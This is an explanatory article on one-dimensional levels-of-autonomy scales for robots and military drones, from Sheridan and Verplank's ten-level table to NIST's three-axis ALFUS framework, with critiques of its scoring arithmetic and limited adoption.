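# Defense and human-robot interaction critiques of one-dimensional autonomy levels

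## What are levels of autonomy?

A level of autonomy is a rank on a single scale that runs from full human control of a machine to full independence of the machine. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have used such scales since the late 1970s to describe underwater robots, aircraft autopilots and other machines that share work with people. Older writing in the field calls these ranks "levels of automation". The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from a 1978 report on undersea robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. In the 2000s US military planners used such a scale for unmanned systems, which are powered physical machines that carry out assigned tasks with no operator aboard. By then some engineers and researchers had begun to argue that a single scale could not describe these machines.

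### Dividing work between people and machines

Designers of machines that people work with have to decide which tasks the machine will do and which the person will do. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, calls this decision function allocation and describes three traditional methods. Designers can give each task to whichever party does it better, automate everything that technology allows and leave the rest to people, or keep a person on any task that would be more expensive to automate. Designers using the first method had a famous reference, a list that Paul Fitts edited in 1951. According to the list, people are better at noticing faint signals, improvising and exercising judgment, while machines are better at speed, force, repetition and computation.

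None of the three works very well. If people get only the leftover tasks, they may not be sure which ones they are responsible for. The Fitts list seems to take more account of people, but Sheridan later objected that applying it requires data about the particular context, and that these data mostly do not exist. People also get tired, so a task that suits an operator in the first hour may not suit them in the tenth. All three methods assign each task permanently and entirely to either the person or the machine.

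Supervisory control falls between direct human control and full autonomy. A person hands a task to a machine that has its own sensors and computer, watches it work, and steps in when necessary. The machine makes its own decisions, but only for short periods and under restricted conditions. One experimental system at MIT in the late 1970s let an operator teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The operator recorded the grip and the half-turn and added a command to pull. The computer then repeated the sequence until the resistance dropped, which meant the nut had come free.

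Engineers had a strong reason to want more autonomous machines for undersea work. Human divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, while remotely operated vehicles had trouble with murky water and delayed signals. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control such vehicles, especially their arms and sensors, with varying amounts of automation. They did not think a fully autonomous robot was possible yet in such a demanding environment. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) write in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels as a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine.

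### The ten-level scale

In the short form that most later writers use, the scale looks like this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
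| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Suppose a drone has to photograph a bridge, and a storm lies across the direct path. At level 1 the operator studies the weather and plots a way around. At level 5 the computer proposes a northern route and flies it only once the operator agrees, so the drone waits if the operator has stepped away. At level 6 the computer proposes the same route and flies it after thirty seconds unless the operator stops it, so the drone goes even if the operator is away. At level 10 the drone turns north regardless of what the operator wants. The route-planning software could be identical at levels 5, 6 and 10. These levels differ in whether a person can stop the drone and whether a person has to act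 before it starts.

The original table ran to three pages and had separate columns for the human's functions and the computer's, with arrows between them. For example, the person requests options and the computer gets them, or the person approves an action and the computer starts it. The short version keeps only the computer's side and usually drops the title, in which Sheridan and Verplank limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step." Choosing a route is arguably one such step, but a whole flight is not. During one flight, a drone might take off at level 10, choose its route at level 5 and point its camera at level 1. Johnson and colleagues complain that researchers gradually stretched the scale far beyond its original scope to cover all the activity of complex teams of people and machines.

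### What the order means

The ten levels form an ordinal scale, meaning that they have an order but the steps between them need not be equal. Finishing places in a race work the same way, since the runner in second place may have beaten the runner in third by a moment or by a minute. So level 8 is not twice as autonomous as level 4, and it makes little sense to average a level 3 and a level 7 and call the result 5. The steps in the table clearly differ in size. Moving from level 2 to level 3 shortens the list of options, while at level 6 the machine goes ahead if the operator says nothing, where at level 5 it would have waited.

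A higher level of autonomy does not necessarily mean a better design. An operator flying near a busy airport might reasonably prefer level 5 to level 10.

An ordinal scale assumes that any two arrangements can be compared and that each step up adds more of the same thing. Sheridan and Verplank's levels may not meet this condition. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer presents, levels 5 and 6 in whether the person must act to start the machine or to stop it, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person finds out afterward. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a computer that filters the options. If the person has no other way of knowing what the options were, the computer may have more power over the outcome than its low rank suggests.

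### Four stages, four levels

Sheridan himself helped replace the single scale with four. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of a human-machine system into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer picks a level of automation for each stage separately. Inagaki illustrates this with airliners. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the warning system may hold back the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, so as not to distract the pilots. This automates the first stage, but the pilots still decide how to deal with the fire. The collision-avoidance system automates part of the decision stage. It tells the pilots to climb, but they may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong, so Inagaki puts it at level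 4. On this model a machine has four levels instead of one, and some machines cannot be ranked against each other. For example, a drone that analyzes images by itself but needs permission for every turn is neither above nor below one that steers itself but leaves image analysis to a person. By 2000, then, the tradition's central model was no longer a single scale, but the ten-line list continued to circulate, often in a version adapted from the 2000 paper.

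### Levels that change during a task

Another refinement, adjustable autonomy, allows a machine's level of autonomy to change during a task. It has many other names, including sliding autonomy, flexible autonomy, dynamic task allocation and adaptive automation, but researchers do not always use these terms in the same way.

Airline pilots change which functions they automate during a flight. In Inagaki's example, the pilots usually control both the aircraft's lateral path and its vertical path during takeoff. In the climb they may automate only the vertical path, and in cruise they often automate both. During descent they may take back control of one. If designers had to fix the allocation for the entire flight, they could automate neither function, only the lateral path, only the vertical path, or both, but none of these options would be practical.

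Inagaki uses the term "adaptive" only for systems with criteria for when to shift a task between human and machine, such as the operator's workload or performance, or a change in the environment. Other shifts are not necessarily improvements. In one of Inagaki's examples, a crew has prepared an automatic landing when air traffic control, because of strong winds, orders them to a runway that lacks the equipment for one. They have to switch off the autopilot and fly a stressful approach over mountains by hand. The allocation changes only because the crew has no alternative.

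There is also the question of whether the human or the computer should make the shift. A common principle in aviation and elsewhere is that the human should keep final authority over the automation. Inagaki doubts that this should hold without exception, citing the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilots reacted at once to a terrain warning but did not retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to retract it could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and the speed brake together. The case is persuasive support for letting a computer resolve an obvious contradiction between two of the pilot's own commands, but not for letting it decide in general when to take over.

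Adjustable autonomy makes levels of autonomy more flexible but still relies on them, since the system itself has to decide, while running, which functions to automate and to what level. Johnson and colleagues count it among the approaches based on levels.

### From description to milestones

Sheridan and Verplank used levels to describe a designer's options, but in the 2000s the Pentagon used them to chart progress. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005), a plan for military drones, included a ten-level scale that the directors of the armed services' research laboratories had adopted. These "Autonomous Control Levels" start with a remotely guided aircraft at level 1. An aircraft can diagnose its own condition in real time at level 2, adapt to failures and flight conditions at level 3, and replan its route on board at level 4. Levels 5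 and above describe groups of aircraft, which first coordinate with one another, then pursue tactical and strategic goals, and at level 10 operate as a fully autonomous swarm.

The roadmap uses these levels as targets for programs to reach by certain dates. A chart plots them against the years 1955 to 2025 and marks existing aircraft and future goals. The Office of the Secretary of Defense judged that Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone, had almost reached level 3. It expected J-UCAS, a planned family of unmanned combat aircraft, to demonstrate at least level 6. It also wrote that progress toward drones that deliver weapons would depend on increasing levels of autonomy.

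Both scales have ten steps, but they measure different things. Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe how a person and a computer divide up one decision. The roadmap's levels describe what an aircraft or a group of aircraft can do, and their labels do not refer to an operator after level 1. The roadmap also assigns a single level to a whole aircraft, which produces some odd results. The Pentagon described the flights of Condor, an experimental drone of the late 1980s, as "fully autonomous" because it flew from takeoff to landing without human intervention. Yet Condor came before Global Hawk, which had not quite reached level 3. And because every level from 5 up concerns groups, a drone flying alone could apparently not rise above level 4, however little help it needed.

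### Three groups of critics

Huang, Messina and colleagues responded to this sort of confusion by trying to build a better measure. In *Autonomy Measures for Robots*, they observed that there were no commonly accepted terms or measures for how autonomous a robot is, and that any such measure would have to cover many dimensions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored their working group from 2003, and the group's members came from the Army, the Air Force, other federal agencies and industry. They developed a framework with three axes, which NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) describes in detail.

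The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, went further in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The task force that wrote the report had been told to find ways for the military to use more autonomy. It reviewed many studies of levels of autonomy that the Department of Defense had paid for, and concluded that they were not much help in designing autonomous systems and were even counterproductive. It recommended a different framework.

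The third group worked mainly at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). Its members there included Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson, Paul Feltovich and Robert Hoffman, who wrote with colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Xerox PARC. They wanted robots that could work with people as teammates, and they thought that levels drew designers' attention to the wrong thing. Johnson and colleagues found it strange that a field devoted to joint work between people and robots focused more on the robot's independence than on how team members depend on one another.

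## How did NIST's ALFUS framework measure autonomy on three axes?

In July 2003, officials and engineers met at NIST for the first workshop on autonomy levels. *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2003) reports that they agreed autonomy depends not only on human involvement but also on how complex the task is and how well the machine adapts to its environment. They saw no sense in the kind of ranking that human involvement alone would produce, in which a washing machine that runs a whole cycle without help is more autonomous than a scouting robot whose operator checks its route every few minutes.

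The group had to work quickly because the Army needed definitions of autonomy levels by October 2003 for its next set of requirements for Future Combat Systems. This program, then in development, had the largest family of robots in the Department of Defense. The participants did not yet agree on what autonomy was. One proposed definition was having free will, and another was the ability to observe, orient, decide and act without human assistance. Some participants preferred to name a few modes of operation instead of numbering levels, because numbers imply that each step adds the same amount of capability. Others replied that soldiers relate to numbers better, and the group settled on a simple scale from 0 or 1 to 10.

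One diagram from the workshop had three axes: the difficulty of the environment, the difficulty of the mission, and the inverse of the operator's workload. It showed a machine as a triangle with one corner on each axis. Huang and colleagues cautioned that the diagram was not a consensus view, but they thought it implied that a vector (a list of numbers) might describe autonomy better than a single scale.

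The group kept all three axes in the 2007 framework and called them mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. At first it used "level of autonomy" for the combination of the three. Later it used that name for the human-independence axis alone, apparently in line with how most researchers used the phrase, and called the combination "contextual autonomous capability". The other two axes provide the context by describing what the machine does without people and where it does it.

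NIST recorded two smaller name changes. The human independence axis had been called "human-robot interaction", which ran opposite to the other axes because more interaction meant less autonomy. The environmental complexity axis had been called "environmental difficulty", which the group found too subjective.

### Mission complexity

NIST sorted the metrics for mission complexity into four groups, the largest of which concerns the tasks themselves. An evaluator looks at how many levels of subtasks a mission breaks down into, how many machines and functions it involves, how many kinds of knowledge it requires, how precise the machine has to be, and how quickly the goals change. A large military mission might break down from a division to a platoon, a single vehicle, its skills and finally its motors. A small mission can also be complex, and NIST gave the examples of a single vehicle getting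 through busy traffic or identifying a person in a large city. Allowing for such missions improves on the scale in the Pentagon's roadmap, where a drone flying alone could apparently never get past level 4.

The second group of metrics covers collaboration, which ranges from none, through cooperation among a machine's own subsystems, to collaboration on the whole mission. The third covers planning, including the percentage of the mission that the machine can perform without a plan prepared in advance. The fourth covers situation awareness, which ranges from perceiving only the machine's own internal state, through understanding its tactical surroundings, to understanding the strategic situation and predicting how it will develop.

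Some of these metrics, such as the number of subtasks, describe the mission, while others, such as the ability to replan, describe the robot. NIST's definition connects the two because it characterizes a robot by the missions it can perform. Even so, a mission complexity of 7 is a little ambiguous, since it could mean that the job is hard or that the robot is good at replanning.

### Environmental complexity

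The central measure of environmental complexity is the "solution ratio". To calculate it, an evaluator divides the number of choices open to the robot by the number that would meet the mission's objectives:

solution ratio = total possible choices / correct choices

If a robot can set off in any of eight directions and two lead toward its goal, the ratio of possible to acceptable directions is 8/2, or 4. On miles of flat, empty fields, every direction is acceptable for a while, so the ratio is 1, the minimum. If no direction works, NIST counted the environment as infinitely complex. An incapacitated robot has no choices, which gives 0/0, and NIST called this undefined.

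NIST's summary table of levels inverts the ratio. It lists a "solution/possibility ratio", which for the same robot would be 2/8, or 0.25, and a lower number means a more complex environment. The inverse is arguably more convenient, because it always falls between 0 and 1 and a dead end gets 0 instead of infinity. But anyone who confused the two versions would rank environments backward. NIST had not yet decided how to convert either ratio into a score from 0 to 10, or how large an area the count of choices should cover.

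The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the choices. Suppose the only way out of a courtyard is a gap that spans 10 degrees of the circle around the robot. If the robot chooses among eight headings and one points through the gap, the ratio is 8. If it chooses among 360 headings, about ten point through the gap and the ratio is about 36, although the courtyard is the same.

The group did notice that a correct choice can also be hard to carry out. The solution ratio can be 1 in an open field, on a railway, in a tunnel through rubble, or on a bridge barely wider than the robot. NIST therefore added a five-step scale of difficulty. It starts with open space, followed by passages that require rudimentary and then high-level perception and planning. The fourth step covers passages with minimal clearance, such as a bridge only 5% wider than the robot, and the fifth covers passages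 that the robot physically cannot use.

Another set of metrics covers how fast, how much and how predictably the environment changes. Road traffic may follow a pattern, while a battle can change at random, and a vehicle can make its own surroundings harder to see by throwing up dust. A further set, on visibility, covers how many features of the environment the robot recognizes and how accurately it recognizes them.

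The group had earlier tried to list every feature of an environment that might matter. NIST still included a draft of this list, with nine categories covering things like terrain, weather, electromagnetic interference and enemy fire, but acknowledged that the entries missed a lot. Clay, for example, might be easy to drive on until hard rain makes even simple maneuvers almost impossible for a light robot.

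### Human independence

The third axis covers what people usually mean by autonomy. Its most straightforward metric is the intervention-time ratio, the time operators spend interacting with the machine divided by the length of the mission. If a scouting mission lasts an hour and the operator spends 15 minutes giving the robot instructions, the ratio is 25%. NIST labeled a second ratio as human planning time divided by mission time but described it as the share of the mission plan that people generate in advance. These are different measures, since a person could draw up the entire plan in only a minute.

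Other metrics on this axis are rankings. One ranks the operator's orders by type. The operator assigns a whole mission at the top rank, and strategic goals, tactical goals, individual tasks or a route at lower ranks. The two lowest ranks are autopilot and direct control of the motors. Another metric ranks how independently the machine communicates. The least independent machines rely on people to decide what to communicate, those in the middle ask the operator for approval, and the most independent identify the right people and negotiate with them.

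Workload was harder to measure. The group had a scale of low, medium and high but had not defined the levels. It considered counting mouse clicks or the screens an operator had to handle, or measuring how much of the time the operator could look away from the screens.

As of 2007, the group also had a candidate metric called "robotic independence", which would adopt the levels that Sheridan and his colleagues had developed. A scale once used to describe autonomy as a whole would then be one of several metrics on one of the three axes.

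NIST summarized the metrics in a table of reference levels from 0 to 10, which *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) reprints. These are the entries for human independence:

| Reference level | Share of mission time with human interaction | What people and the machine do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Approaching 0% | The machine performs on its own and negotiates with the appropriate people |
| 7–9 | 6–35% | People provide strategic goals; the machine informs them |
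| 4–6 | 36–65% | People approve decisions and provide tactical goals |
| 1–3 | 66–95% | People decide and provide waypoints, the points along a route |
| 0 | No figure | People operate the machine by remote control |

The scouting robot with a ratio of 25% would fall at level 7, 8, or 9. The table gives all three levels the same description, and NIST left it to users to define the individual levels for their own programs.

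The second and third columns can also give different levels. If the robot stops 20 times during the hour and waits for approval, and the operator takes 18 seconds to answer each time, the total is six minutes, or 10% of the mission, which corresponds to levels 7 to 9. But a robot that needs a person to approve its decisions belongs at levels 4 to 6.

A cautious operator might watch the screen for an entire mission while the robot does everything. NIST recognized that people can take part throughout without performing any of the machine's functions, and argued that the autonomy level should therefore depend on how much the machine contributes. It sketched a complementary method based on its definition of autonomy, a machine's own ability to sense, perceive, analyze, communicate, plan, make decisions and act to achieve its assigned goals. An evaluator asks who performs these seven functions.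 At the lowest level, a person controls all of them remotely. At the intermediate levels, in ascending order, the person leads, the two share control about equally, or the machine leads. At the highest level, the machine performs them all. "About equally" could mean that each side contributes between 45% and 55%, but NIST did not explain how to measure percentages for functions such as perceiving.

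According to Huang and colleagues, participants in the first workshop had suggested that human and robot involvement should not be fractions that add up to one. A person may interact with a capable robot on a more abstract level, and well-designed interaction might greatly enhance what the system can do. On the intervention-time metric, however, every additional minute of interaction makes the robot count as less independent.

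### From metrics to scores

To score a machine, an evaluator first chooses the metrics that apply to its mission and weights each by importance. The evaluator then breaks the mission into tasks and subtasks until the smallest ones are detailed enough to assess, scores each of these on the chosen metrics, and averages the results. A weighted average of the subtasks' scores gives the score for the task above them, and so on until the whole mission has a score on each of the three axes. If the machine is only a concept and nobody can break the mission down fully, the evaluator can apply the metrics to the first level of tasks instead.

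By 2005 the group was building a spreadsheet-based tool to do the arithmetic. NIST illustrated it with a mission to reconnoiter a route, whose main tasks include following tactically and reconnoitering an avenue of approach. One of the smallest subtasks is to move to a standoff position, a place at a safe distance. It scores 6 on one mission-complexity metric with a weight of 1, and 8 on another with a weight of 1.2. NIST calculated its composite score as follows:

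(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 15.6 / 2 = 7.8

This is not a proper weighted average, because NIST divided by the number of metrics, 2, instead of the sum of the weights, 2.2. Dividing by 2.2 would give about 7.1. Under NIST's formula, a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would get (10 + 12) / 2 = 11, on a scale that ends at 10.

The example also conflicts with NIST's instructions. Until NIST had guidelines for choosing weights, evaluators were to give each metric a weight of 1, or 0 if it was irrelevant. With two weights of 1, the score would be 7. The 1.2 may be a leftover, since the group had stopped focusing on the tool until it could agree on the metrics.

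Even weights of 0 and 1 distort the score if the evaluator divides by the number of metrics. If the second metric is irrelevant, the formula gives (6 × 1 + 8 × 0) / 2 = 3, which is half the correct score. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the correct score of 6. NIST asked whether the weights should add up to a fixed number such as one, which would have solved the problem, but it left the question open.

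Correcting the formula would not fix every problem with averaging. If a task consists of the standoff move, with its score of 7.8, and another subtask with a score of 5, the average is 6.4. Adding a third, very easy subtask with a score of 2 lowers the average to about 4.9. The task's complexity score falls even though the robot must still do everything it did before, plus the new subtask. An evaluator could avoid this by scoring the larger task directly, which NIST also allowed, but the two methods might give different answers for the same task. NIST wrote that this part of the process needed further investigation.

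Some of the metrics are also ordinal, which makes their weighted averages doubtful, because averaging treats the steps between values as equal. A percentage of mission time has equal steps, but the ranking of commands from motor control to whole missions may not, and neither may a workload rating of low, medium or high. NIST itself wrote that the differences between consecutive levels of autonomy might not be constant, and mentioned a suggestion to use a logarithmic scale.

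### Averages that hide a weakness

Averaging a robot's scores can overstate its ability when one of them is low. NIST gave the example of a robot with low perception scores, which may be unable to support complex tactical behavior however well it does on other metrics. In that case, NIST advised evaluators to use the lower of the two scores instead of the average.

In the slides *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, Huang compared three ways to combine the metrics for mission complexity. The "serial" method adds up all the values and rescales the total to a number from 0 to 10. It is simple, but a machine with very high scores on most metrics could reach level 7 despite latency so poor that it reacts much too slowly. The "parallel" method takes the lowest value. This assures the user that no metric is worse than the score indicates, but it is too restrictive and makes machines expensive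 to develop, because every metric has to reach the required level. The "hybrid" method sorts the metrics into four categories (observe, orient, decide and act), uses the serial method within each category, and then takes the lowest of the four results.

An invented example shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose a robot has two scores in each category:

| Category | Scores | Category average |
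|---|---|---|
| Observe | 9 and 7 | 8 |
| Orient | 6 and 8 | 7 |
| Decide | 8 and 8 | 8 |
| Act | 9 and 1 | 5 |

The 1 is for latency. The serial method gives the robot a 7, the parallel method a 1 and the hybrid method a 5. The hybrid score at least shows a problem with how the robot acts, but greatly understates it, because no one would guess from a 5 that the robot may be useless. Huang put a question mark after the hybrid method and listed no advantages or drawbacks for it.

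So the same robot could be at level 1, 5 or 7. Which level to use probably depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to send the robot into a minefield would want to know its lowest score, while someone tracking a research program's general progress might prefer the average.

### Where the axes overlap

The three axes are most useful if each measures something different, but NIST admitted that they might not be totally independent. Mission and environment overlap the most, since every mission takes place in some environment and an environment matters only if there is a mission in it. For a rescue robot, a distant ocean is irrelevant, the rubble pile it has to search is very relevant, and the victims in the pile are part of the mission itself. NIST drew a spectrum from irrelevant surroundings to pure mission but had no rule for where the environment ends and the mission begins.

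The mission and environment axes risk counting the same thing twice, because NIST listed adversaries as a source of mission complexity and enemy fire as a feature of the environment. An evaluator who adds hostile troops to a scenario could raise both scores. The group considered merging the two axes, and both NIST and Huang included a simplified diagram that does so. Most participants still preferred three axes because they highlight what people should think about. That is a decent reason to use the axes as a checklist, but a weaker one for adding or averaging the scores.

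The group also debated whether a mission's complexity depends on human independence. People and machines may do a job differently and divide it into different subtasks, which suggests that the complexity changes with who does the work. But a mission has the same requirements whoever performs it. NIST did not resolve this question, or the similar one of whether an environment is equally complex for a robot and a person.

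### Ants and robots

Participants often asked whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous robot. NIST answered that both might get the highest level in a global frame of reference, since neither needs a human. They would then differ in mission and environmental complexity. Alternatively, the levels could be relative, so that evaluators would compare ants with ants and robots with similar robots.

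Relative levels compare a machine only with others in its category, so a ground vehicle is not marked down because it cannot fly. They also avoid ranking large vehicles against small ones, which has no general answer if the large one can cross wide ditches and the small one can cross narrow bridges. But somebody has to choose the categories, and NIST was unsure how narrow to make them. They could depend on the machine's size, mission, environment or program, and aircraft might need separate categories for fixed wings and rotors.

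One of the ALFUS group's objectives was to let people compare robotic technologies formally and methodically, but NIST conceded that comparisons between different programs "might or might not be feasible." An autonomy level could also vary during a single mission as conditions changed and people stepped in or withdrew. NIST typically used levels as general, or nominal, ratings of a machine or task, but it had not settled how the nominal level related to the levels at particular moments.

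The ditch and the bridge also show how much a machine's hardware can matter. A faster processor, a camera with a wider view or a longer arm could let a robot handle harder missions and environments without making it any better at planning. NIST thought the existing axes might account for these differences, but it also suggested a possible fourth axis, the "performer". This axis would cover how many missions a machine can handle, whether it can do them concurrently, and how easily it can switch between them, and NIST noted that it might need a new set of metrics.

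### Three profiles with the same total

Once a machine has a score on each axis, it is tempting to add them up. NIST asked what designers should make of three profiles, given here in the order mission complexity, environmental complexity, human independence:

- (5, 5, 5)
- (2, 5, 8)
- (7, 2, 6)

Each machine's scores add up to 15, but it is hard to see what shared property that total measures. According to the reference table, the first machine does single-vehicle missions in a changing but fairly simple environment, with people involved about half of the time. The second does only basic subsystem tasks in the same sort of environment, but it needs much less help. The third takes part in team missions in a simple, static environment, and people approve its decisions.

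The separate scores in each profile are more informative than their sum. NIST proposed that the risk of a mission rises with the gap between the capability it requires and the capability the machine has, and that a gap can occur on any axis. Suppose the mission requires (5, 5, 5). The second machine falls three levels short on mission complexity, and the third falls three levels short on environmental complexity. Their surpluses on other axes do not make up for this, since being good at teamwork does not help a robot find its way in changing surroundings. One machine clearly outranks another only if it is at least as good on all three axes and better on at least one, and none of these three outranks another by that standard.

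NIST nevertheless included a hypothetical method for combining the three axes into one level. An evaluator scores each axis from 0 to 3 and adds the scores to get a level from 0 to 9, with level 10 reserved for the ultimate goal. Something like a washing machine, which does simple tasks in simple surroundings with little human involvement, gets 0 + 0 + 3 = 3, near the bottom of the scale. But a machine that carries out highly complex missions in highly complex environments entirely by remote control gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6. This result is strange, because a robot with no independence gets twice the autonomy level of one that hardly needs an operator. The method assumes that a step on any axis counts as much as a step on any other, which NIST described only as a hypothesis.

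The group generally agreed that a single number for contextual autonomous capability was oversimplified, and NIST grayed it out in a diagram of the framework's layers. Huang's slides still include a line labeled "Autonomy Level" that runs from 0 to 10. At the low end, a simple machine does simple work in a simple environment with a lot of human interaction. Toward the high end, the missions and environments get harder as the interaction decreases. This scale works only if the three axes rise together, and the group had introduced separate axes because they sometimes do not.

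NIST also kept the old name in its 2008 terminology, defining "level of autonomy" as equivalent to the human-independence axis. It defined an unmanned system broadly enough to include stationary powered machines, so a washing machine would seem to qualify. Under these definitions, a washing machine in the middle of a cycle has a very high level of autonomy, and a reader needs the other two axes to see how simple its work is.

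## Why was ALFUS little used?

Military users of robots wanted the ALFUS working group to provide common definitions, so that different organizations could discuss their machines, and a way to state how much autonomy a machine needed. The definitions spread to several other documents, but the scores did not catch on. Only a handful of published studies seem to have used the three axes, or something like them, to rate real machines.

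The judgment that ALFUS was little used rests on thin evidence, because nobody appears to have counted every use. In *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems*, Durst, Gray and colleagues (2014) wrote that the field had not yet validated and adopted any measure of autonomy, but they had a reason to stress this gap because they were proposing their own measure. NIST's 2005 progress report on ALFUS has at least 87 scholarly citations, but these are weak evidence of use, since citing a framework takes far less work than scoring a robot with it.

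### A vocabulary that spread

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) lists documents that had begun to adopt, cite or otherwise use the ALFUS group's terms. They include two ASTM International standards, a Pentagon safety guide for unmanned systems, and the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS), a common set of rules for how robots and their controllers exchange messages. The report's wording is loose, so some of these documents may only mention ALFUS. The list also concerns the group's 2004 terminology volume, not its scoring method, which the group did not publish in full until December 2007.

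Definitions are much easier to borrow than scores, because a standards committee can copy a definition of "semi-autonomous" without testing a robot or agreeing on what counts as a score of 7.

Later papers did not always use the version of ALFUS that the group preferred. *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (2019) uses ALFUS to help describe artificial military scenarios. It derives an overall level from scores of 0 to 3 on each axis, a method that NIST had offered only as a hypothesis. It also calls the third axis "human interaction", which is similar to a name the group had dropped. *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2024) calls the same axis "human interface" and cites a 2005 paper.

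*Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* reprinted the table of reference levels in 2025 but did not use the full method to score a spacecraft. There seems to be no published ALFUS score for a robot or an AI system from 2025 or 2026, though this is hard to confirm.

### Eight vehicles on three axes

The broadest attempt to score real machines apparently came early. In the summer of 2007, engineers at Southwest Research Institute in San Antonio gave eight ground vehicles a score from 0 to 10 on each axis:

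| Vehicle | What it did | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavLab 5 | Steered itself from Pittsburgh to San Diego | 4 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| ARGO | Steered itself on a tour of Italy | 4 | 7 | 8 | 19 |
| Houston Metro bus | Drove itself in a highway demonstration | 5 | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| CyberCar | Carried people in restricted urban areas | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
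| Spirit | Explored Mars | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| XUV Demo III | Scouted terrain for the Army | 6 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| Crusher | Crossed rough terrain at high speed | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Stanley | Won a 132-mile robot race in the desert | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |

The engineers compared what they already knew about each vehicle with the reference table and picked the closest level, without testing the vehicles themselves. They described these ratings as subjective and only illustrative. This method took little effort, but it skipped breaking missions into subtasks. They also did not use the group's spreadsheet, because the metrics had changed since the group built it.

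Some of the scores are hard to explain. The engineers gave NavLab 5 a 6. It steered itself for 98.2% of its trip, while a researcher worked the throttle and brake. A score based on steering alone would be close to 10, because people were involved for less than 2% of the trip, but a score that included the pedals would be near the bottom of the scale, because a person was involved the whole time.

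The environmental scores are also odd. Stanley's desert course had washed-out tracks, winding mountain roads and steep drop-offs, yet it scored one point below the highways that NavLab 5 drove on. The engineers may have marked the desert down because its obstacles did not move, unlike highway traffic. But that would not explain why Spirit's environment on Mars, which also had no traffic, scored 7, the same as the highways.

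All eight totals fall between 17 and 21. The engineers took this to mean that a challenge on one axis usually requires simplifying something on the others. That may be true, but the totals are also poor for distinguishing machines, since a car on Italian roads and a rover on Mars both got 19. The separate scores are more useful because they show, for example, that Stanley needed almost no help but had a simple job, since the organizers had specified the route in advance.

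The engineers had advice from members of the working group, including Huang and Messina, but still found it very hard to keep the axes separate, especially mission and environment. They also struggled with vehicles that had not taken part in a public demonstration, because little had been published about what those vehicles could do.

### Drones in confined spaces

A later project, DECISIVE, based its scores on actual tests. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022) covers small drones that fly underground or in cramped indoor spaces. Evaluators test each ability, such as mapping, on its own. They then reuse the data to calculate a score for each of the three axes and a combined score, so they don't have to run extra tests for autonomy. For example, a drone gets a 0 for environmental complexity if it cannot perform efficiently even in simple surroundings.

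The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) describes its three axes as similar to those of ALFUS. Evaluators can add or remove features on each axis to suit their mission. This is convenient for someone choosing among drones that have all flown the same tests. But two teams that pick different features will get scores they cannot compare, and formal comparison was one purpose of ALFUS. DECISIVE is probably best seen as building on ALFUS without adopting its scoring method.

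### The effort of a full evaluation

The best-documented explanation for the lack of scores is that the full method required too much work. Huang and his coauthors considered rating a machine by averaging the levels of all the missions it performs, but noted that this might mean breaking down every mission in every required environment, which would take an "enormous amount of effort."

Suppose a robot has ten missions, each with 50 basic subtasks, and must work in five environments. If evaluators use 15 metrics, they need 10 × 50 × 5 × 15 = 37,500 scores for a single robot. They could score a sample instead, but would then have to agree on which missions and environments were representative.

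They would also have to agree on the subtasks. Huang and colleagues recommended a standard method from NIST's own architecture for robot control, but acknowledged that robots with different abilities may need different breakdowns of the same task, which can lead to different averages.

ALFUS also lacked scales and weights. After 17 workshops, participants still had many new ideas about what the metrics should be, and the group listed easy-to-use scales as a high priority for future work. In a separate 2007 paper on homeland security, manufacturing and defense, NIST was still examining how people might apply the framework.

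Even a finished version of ALFUS would have required access to the machine and somewhere to test it. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) similarly criticizes existing measures in general because people can use them only during design or testing. It proposes a measure based on a machine's visible behavior while it is running. Among other things, this could help a military recognize someone else's autonomous system, which it could hardly put through an ALFUS evaluation.

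Laboratories could also get useful answers without ALFUS. Idaho National Laboratory hosted the group's sixteenth workshop in April 2007, and at about that time its researchers were developing their own composite performance score. In one experiment, people used a robot to find radiation sources after a simulated dirty bomb explosion. The score combined measures such as the time taken, the operator's confusion and the accuracy of the search.

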